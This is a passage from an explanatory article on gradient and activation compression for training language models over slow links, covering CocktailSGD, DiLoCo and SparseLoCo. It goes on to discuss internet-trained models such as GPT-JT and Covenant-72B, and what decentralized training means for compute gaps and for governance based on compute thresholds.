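*CocktailSGD* has the same first author as the AQ-SGD paper, Jue Wang. It applies the three methods in sequence. At each step, the machines use a shared seed to pick the same random subset of the parameters. Each machine takes the updates it has accumulated for these parameters since it last communicated them, selects the largest ones, and rounds them to a few bits. The machines then exchange the rounded updates and add them up.

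The exchange runs while the GPUs compute the next step, so its result arrives one step late and the machines' copies of the model drift apart a little between exchanges. Yuan compares the random selection to local training. If the machines pick a tenth of the parameters each time, any given parameter is a candidate for exchange about once in ten steps.

The README in the *CocktailSGD* repository gives example settings of 0.1 for the random share, 0.2 for the top-K share, and 4 bits. For every 1,000 parameters, these settings work out as follows.

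| Stage | Numbers left | Bits for the values |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Random tenth | 100 | 1,600 |
| Largest fifth of those | 20 | 320 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 20 | 80 |

The three factors multiply to 10 × 5 × 4 = 200. The machine must still mark which 20 of the 100 numbers it kept, and a mask with one bit per number takes 100 bits, more than the 80 bits for the values. The total is 180 bits, or about 89-fold compression. Because the random selection comes first, the mask has to cover only a tenth of the parameters.

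In *CocktailSGD*, Zhang and his co-authors reported compressing gradients up to 117 times while fine-tuning models with up to 20 billion parameters, without harming convergence. Compressing 16-bit gradients that much would take slightly stronger settings than the example or a more compact way to mark positions. At 500 Mbps, training was about 1.2 times slower than on a data-center network. The gradients of a 20-billion-parameter model fill 40 gigabytes at 16 bits. Sending them once at 500 Mbps takes almost 11 minutes. Compressing them 117 times reduces that to 5.5 seconds, and a GPU can plausibly keep computing during that time.

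Yuan's slides compare the methods on two open models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. The team trained both to follow instructions, first with ordinary 16-bit averaging and then with CocktailSGD, local training and top-K separately, each of these three at 100-fold compression. Yuan concluded that the techniques complement each other and combine well. However, a single method should do worst at such strong compression, so the comparison doesn't show whether local training or top-K alone would be good enough at 20- or 30-fold compression on a somewhat faster link. It also tracks only the loss during training, which is a limited guide to how well the finished models handle new tasks.

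CocktailSGD reduces the traffic between copies of the model, but not the activations passed between stages. The repository's example trains four copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each split into two stages, and its settings don't include compression between stages. Someone whose links between stages are also slow would need to add a method like AQ-SGD.

### Why fine-tuning is the easier test

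Both papers have "fine-tuning" in their titles, and their results may not carry over to pretraining. A model being fine-tuned starts close to its final state, so it changes slowly. The learning rate scales the size of each update. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a learning rate of 0.000005, while the pretraining run in *TAH-QUANT* used a peak rate 30 times as high. Larger updates make activations change more between visits, which increases the rounding error in AQ-SGD. They also make a delayed gradient more outdated by the time it arrives. Wang and colleagues noticed that larger models tolerated compression better, and suggested that the lower learning rates used for those models might be the reason.

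CocktailSGD is more likely to work for pretraining than AQ-SGD because it accumulates updates for each parameter, so the training text doesn't have to repeat. But pretraining lasts far longer than fine-tuning, and a small loss of quality per step could add up. *Radius*, which presents a method for sending fewer gradients during pretraining, argues that older compression methods rest on outdated assumptions: a very slow network, a crude way of choosing which gradients to send, or a fixed optimizer such as SGD with momentum. The first assumption still holds for scattered GPUs. The assumption about the optimizer is a more serious problem, because teams that pretrain language models mostly use Adam or its relatives, and a compression method that works with one optimizer may not work with another.

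*Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* (2025) later applied Top-K and error feedback to pretraining, using them on the updates that machines accumulate over many steps of local training.

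## What has been trained over the internet, and what it means for control of AI

Scheduling and compression also support an argument about who can build AI. The argument assumes that engineers can work around slow links even for large models, that people outside the biggest companies can gather enough spare GPUs, and that wider access to training would spread power over AI and that this would be good. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that slow links are manageable, but much less for the other two assumptions.

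### GPT-JT

In November 2022 Together released GPT-JT, which it made by training GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, on another 3.53 billion tokens. The last quarter of those tokens mixed ordinary text with instructions and worked reasoning. The team trained four copies of the model in parallel over links of at most 1 Gbps. According to Together AI's *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022), ordinary averaging across the copies would have moved 633 terabytes per machine, which takes 1,440 hours at that speed. The team cut this to 12.7 terabytes, or about 28 hours.

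Together AI put the extra training time at under 50 percent. Yuan later put it at 30 percent, compared with a 100 Gbps data-center network. These figures are compatible, but the descriptions of the method differ. Together AI described combining an optimizer from its earlier research with local training that skips exchanges at random, and credited two outside methods, lo-fi and ProxSkip, as inspiration. Yuan's slides name the method as CocktailSGD. The team may have used the later name for an early version, since CocktailSGD's random selection has much the same effect as skipping exchanges.

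GPT-JT ranked just behind a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT with almost 30 times as many parameters on RAFT, a test of text classification, according to The Decoder's *GPT-JT is an open source GPT-3 alternative with a decentralized approach*. GPT-JT's strong result probably came mostly from its instruction data, because training over slow links can at best match ordinary training. The run used only eight A100 GPUs, which fit in a single server, so the team could have avoided the slow links altogether.

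### Longer runs with fewer exchanges

Most later projects rely more heavily on local training. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. After a fixed number of local steps, each participant calculates how far its parameters have moved from the shared starting point. The participants average these differences and each apply the result to that starting point, so their copies match again.

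The research group Epoch AI reviewed this work in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). DiLoCo's developers found that participants could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. But the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the computation by a third. If that trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to reach the same quality.

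Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 machines, each with eight H100 GPUs, computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates. This was full pretraining over the internet, which none of the experiments of 2022 and 2023 had attempted. The model was weak for its size. It answered 32.7 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 percent. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which took a similar amount of computation, scored 41.7 percent.

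In DiLoCo, every participant must hold the whole model, which rules out most home GPUs. Pluralis Research instead splits the model into pipeline stages. Its Protocol Models method restricts the activations to a small set of directions, so describing them takes far fewer numbers and the messages shrink up to 100-fold. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers. Unlike AQ-SGD, Protocol Models also reduces traffic for text that the model sees only once.

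### Covenant-72B

The largest of these runs ended in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes how a 72-billion-parameter model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join without approval. The table compares its compute with that of the earlier runs, counting six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines |
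|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-JT (2022) | 6 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4, with 2 A100s each |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each |

The participants, or peers, used SparseLoCo with 30 local steps between exchanges. Like CocktailSGD, the method sends only the largest values and rounds them. Each peer divides the change in its parameters into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest in each block. Error feedback carries 95 percent of the remainder over to the next round. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits (at 32 bits per number) to 896, about 146-fold. The small blocks keep the positions short, much as the random selection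 does in CocktailSGD.

Epoch AI's review also compares SparseLoCo to CocktailSGD. But Lidin and colleagues cite none of the three papers by Zhang and his co-authors, so the resemblance doesn't show that those papers influenced the run. Lidin and colleagues also didn't need a scheduler like the one from 2022, because each peer's GPUs are in one place and exchange the heavy traffic over fast local links. Only the compressed updates cross the internet.

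Lidin and colleagues report that the peers computed for 20 minutes per round and then waited 70 seconds, which kept the GPUs busy 94.5 percent of the time. That wait is hard to reconcile with the reported link speeds of 110 Mbps for sending and 500 Mbps for receiving. One compressed update is about 2 gigabytes. At those speeds, sending it would take 143 seconds and fetching the updates of 19 other peers would take ten minutes, so the GPUs would be busy only about 62 percent of the time. The 70 seconds would roughly fit links eight times as fast, so the team may have meant megabytes per second.

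When anyone can join a training run, some peers may send useless or harmful updates, a problem the 2022 experiments left out. A program called Gauntlet checks for this by measuring the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a peer's update. It also tests whether the update lowers the loss more on the text assigned to that peer than on other text. If it doesn't, the peer may have copied someone else's work and receives a negative score. On average, 24 peers submitted updates each round and Gauntlet accepted 17. At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run, so training continued even as many peers joined and left.

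Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B trailed Llama 2 70B by 4 to 5 points on two tests of common sense. The comparison cannot measure how much the slow links hurt performance, because the two models learned from different text and better data may have hidden some of the loss. It does show that training over the internet can produce a competent large model. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, judged in his newsletter Import AI that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned in 2026 (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*).

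BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a model about 14 times the size on the same network.

### The gap in computing power

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, so Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

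Recent growth looks slower than 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report appeared 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than the growth in computation used to train frontier models. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but much of the earlier growth was from a very small base.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Covenant-72B used about 210 times less than 10²⁶, which suggests that the gap between it and those models was smaller than the estimated factor of 1,000.

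Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, so the largest may have used more computation, and it does not correct the estimate for Grok 4. Kaplan also attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. An internet project without those algorithms would need more computation to train an equally good model. Covenant-72B used more than half as much computation as Llama 2 70B and reached roughly the same standard three years later. The gap in computation may therefore be smaller than it seemed, but an internet project also has to close a gap in know-how.

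The gap in computing speed is wider. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network could carry out 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, about 300 times fewer than a frontier data center. The settings of the Covenant-72B run imply a much lower speed. Twenty peers processed 236 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes, which comes to 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, almost 4,000 times fewer than the data center.

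Epoch AI put the world's total stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest data center held less than 2 percent. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow. Other companies use the rest or rent it out, so it isn't spare.

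Epoch AI therefore also looked at how much computing equipment volunteers and investors had gathered in the past. At its peak, Folding@home could have carried out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the number used to train the previous generation of frontier models. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data center that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The upper figure depends on people buying new hardware because it is profitable, as Bitcoin miners do, so it is little help in estimating how much idle equipment owners would lend.

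Covenant-72B also needed more than idle home equipment, since each peer had to have at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-center chips. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, is better suited to scattered machines. They can write the attempts separately and send back only the text, so Prime Intellect could use more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. But it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting.

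### Together's move to data centers

Together took a similar path. In June 2023 Yuan described a "Together Decentralized Cloud" that connected idle computers at universities, and reported 60,000 GPU-hours of use and ten open models. By early 2024, Prakash told Latent Space, the company had between 7,000 and 8,000 GPUs, mostly A100s and H100s. That many GPUs provide 60,000 GPU-hours in about eight hours. The company was combining data centers around the world instead of renting from the largest cloud providers.

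The interviewers asked Zhang why Together's founders never used the word "federated", which usually describes training on data that stays with its owners. Zhang replied that people used the word in so many ways that it was losing its precise meaning. He described the company's infrastructure as "disaggregated". The machines differ in location, reliability and type, and Together's software hides these differences from customers, whereas Amazon's customers know which region they are using.

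Prakash still called this approach decentralized, but the word now referred to where the company got its machines. Together could run such a cloud without training any model across two sites. Its growth is therefore evidence of demand for GPUs sourced from many suppliers, but provides little evidence about whether training over slow links is worthwhile. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid such training because they can afford more efficient data centers.

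### Who gains control

Yuan and colleagues wrote in their 2022 scheduling paper that decentralization could "shift the balance of power positively" but would need new forms of governance, and they warned of a "lack of control" over cheap computing power. When GPT-JT appeared later that year, Clark went further and called it an "attack on the political economy of AI", as The Decoder reported. Clark argued that a few groups with large central computers had driven much of AI development until then, and that collectives could now pool their machines over poor internet links. A run on eight GPUs was slight evidence for this, though Covenant-72B later made the prediction look more reasonable.

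Together's own argument about control of AI relied more on openness than on training across distant computers. GPT-JT combined an open model, open datasets and published methods from several groups, and Together released the result so that others could improve it. Zhang told Latent Space that ideas should be open and that publishing them helped the company attract researchers. Some of the company's software stayed closed, at least for the time being.

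A model can also be developed openly on machines that sit together. Marin, a project that publishes its code, data and training logs while a run is still in progress, began training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (2026), Percy Liang, one of Together's founders, started the project at Stanford, and the run needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than five times as many as Covenant-72B needed, and Marin's run uses 11 tightly connected Nvidia systems. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the computing power to a gift from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, named for Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Outsiders can study the run, but it could take place only because a donor agreed to pay for it, a dependence that a network open to anyone avoids.

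Such a network can still concentrate power in other ways. Covenant AI ran its project on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. It left the network a month after announcing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping authority over the network and taking "punitive actions". This is one side's account, but it does show that spreading GPUs among many owners does not determine who sets the rules and rewards.

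Many proposals for controlling AI assume that frontier training happens in a few large data centers, which governments can find and inspect. Epoch AI points out that training over the internet limits which models such rules can reach. For now, internet runs are too small to fall under most of these rules anyway. In supporting California's AI law SB 53, Anthropic described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the lower figure. At the speed of that run, a network would need four years to reach 10²⁵ operations, but one ten times as large would need less than five months.

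Kaplan's figures make any such threshold harder to set. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that if frontier models need so little computation, agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters may fail sooner than their designers expected. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that matching Anthropic's strongest models would still take about 10²⁶ operations. Both comments are informal, and Nesov's estimate relies on guesses about models whose details Anthropic keeps private.

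The concern applies at least as much to an ordinary hidden cluster as to training over the internet. Covenant-72B ran on a public blockchain, and every participant could see where the others stored their updates, so a government could easily have noticed the run. Stopping it would have been harder, because new peers joined when others left and no one owned all the machines.
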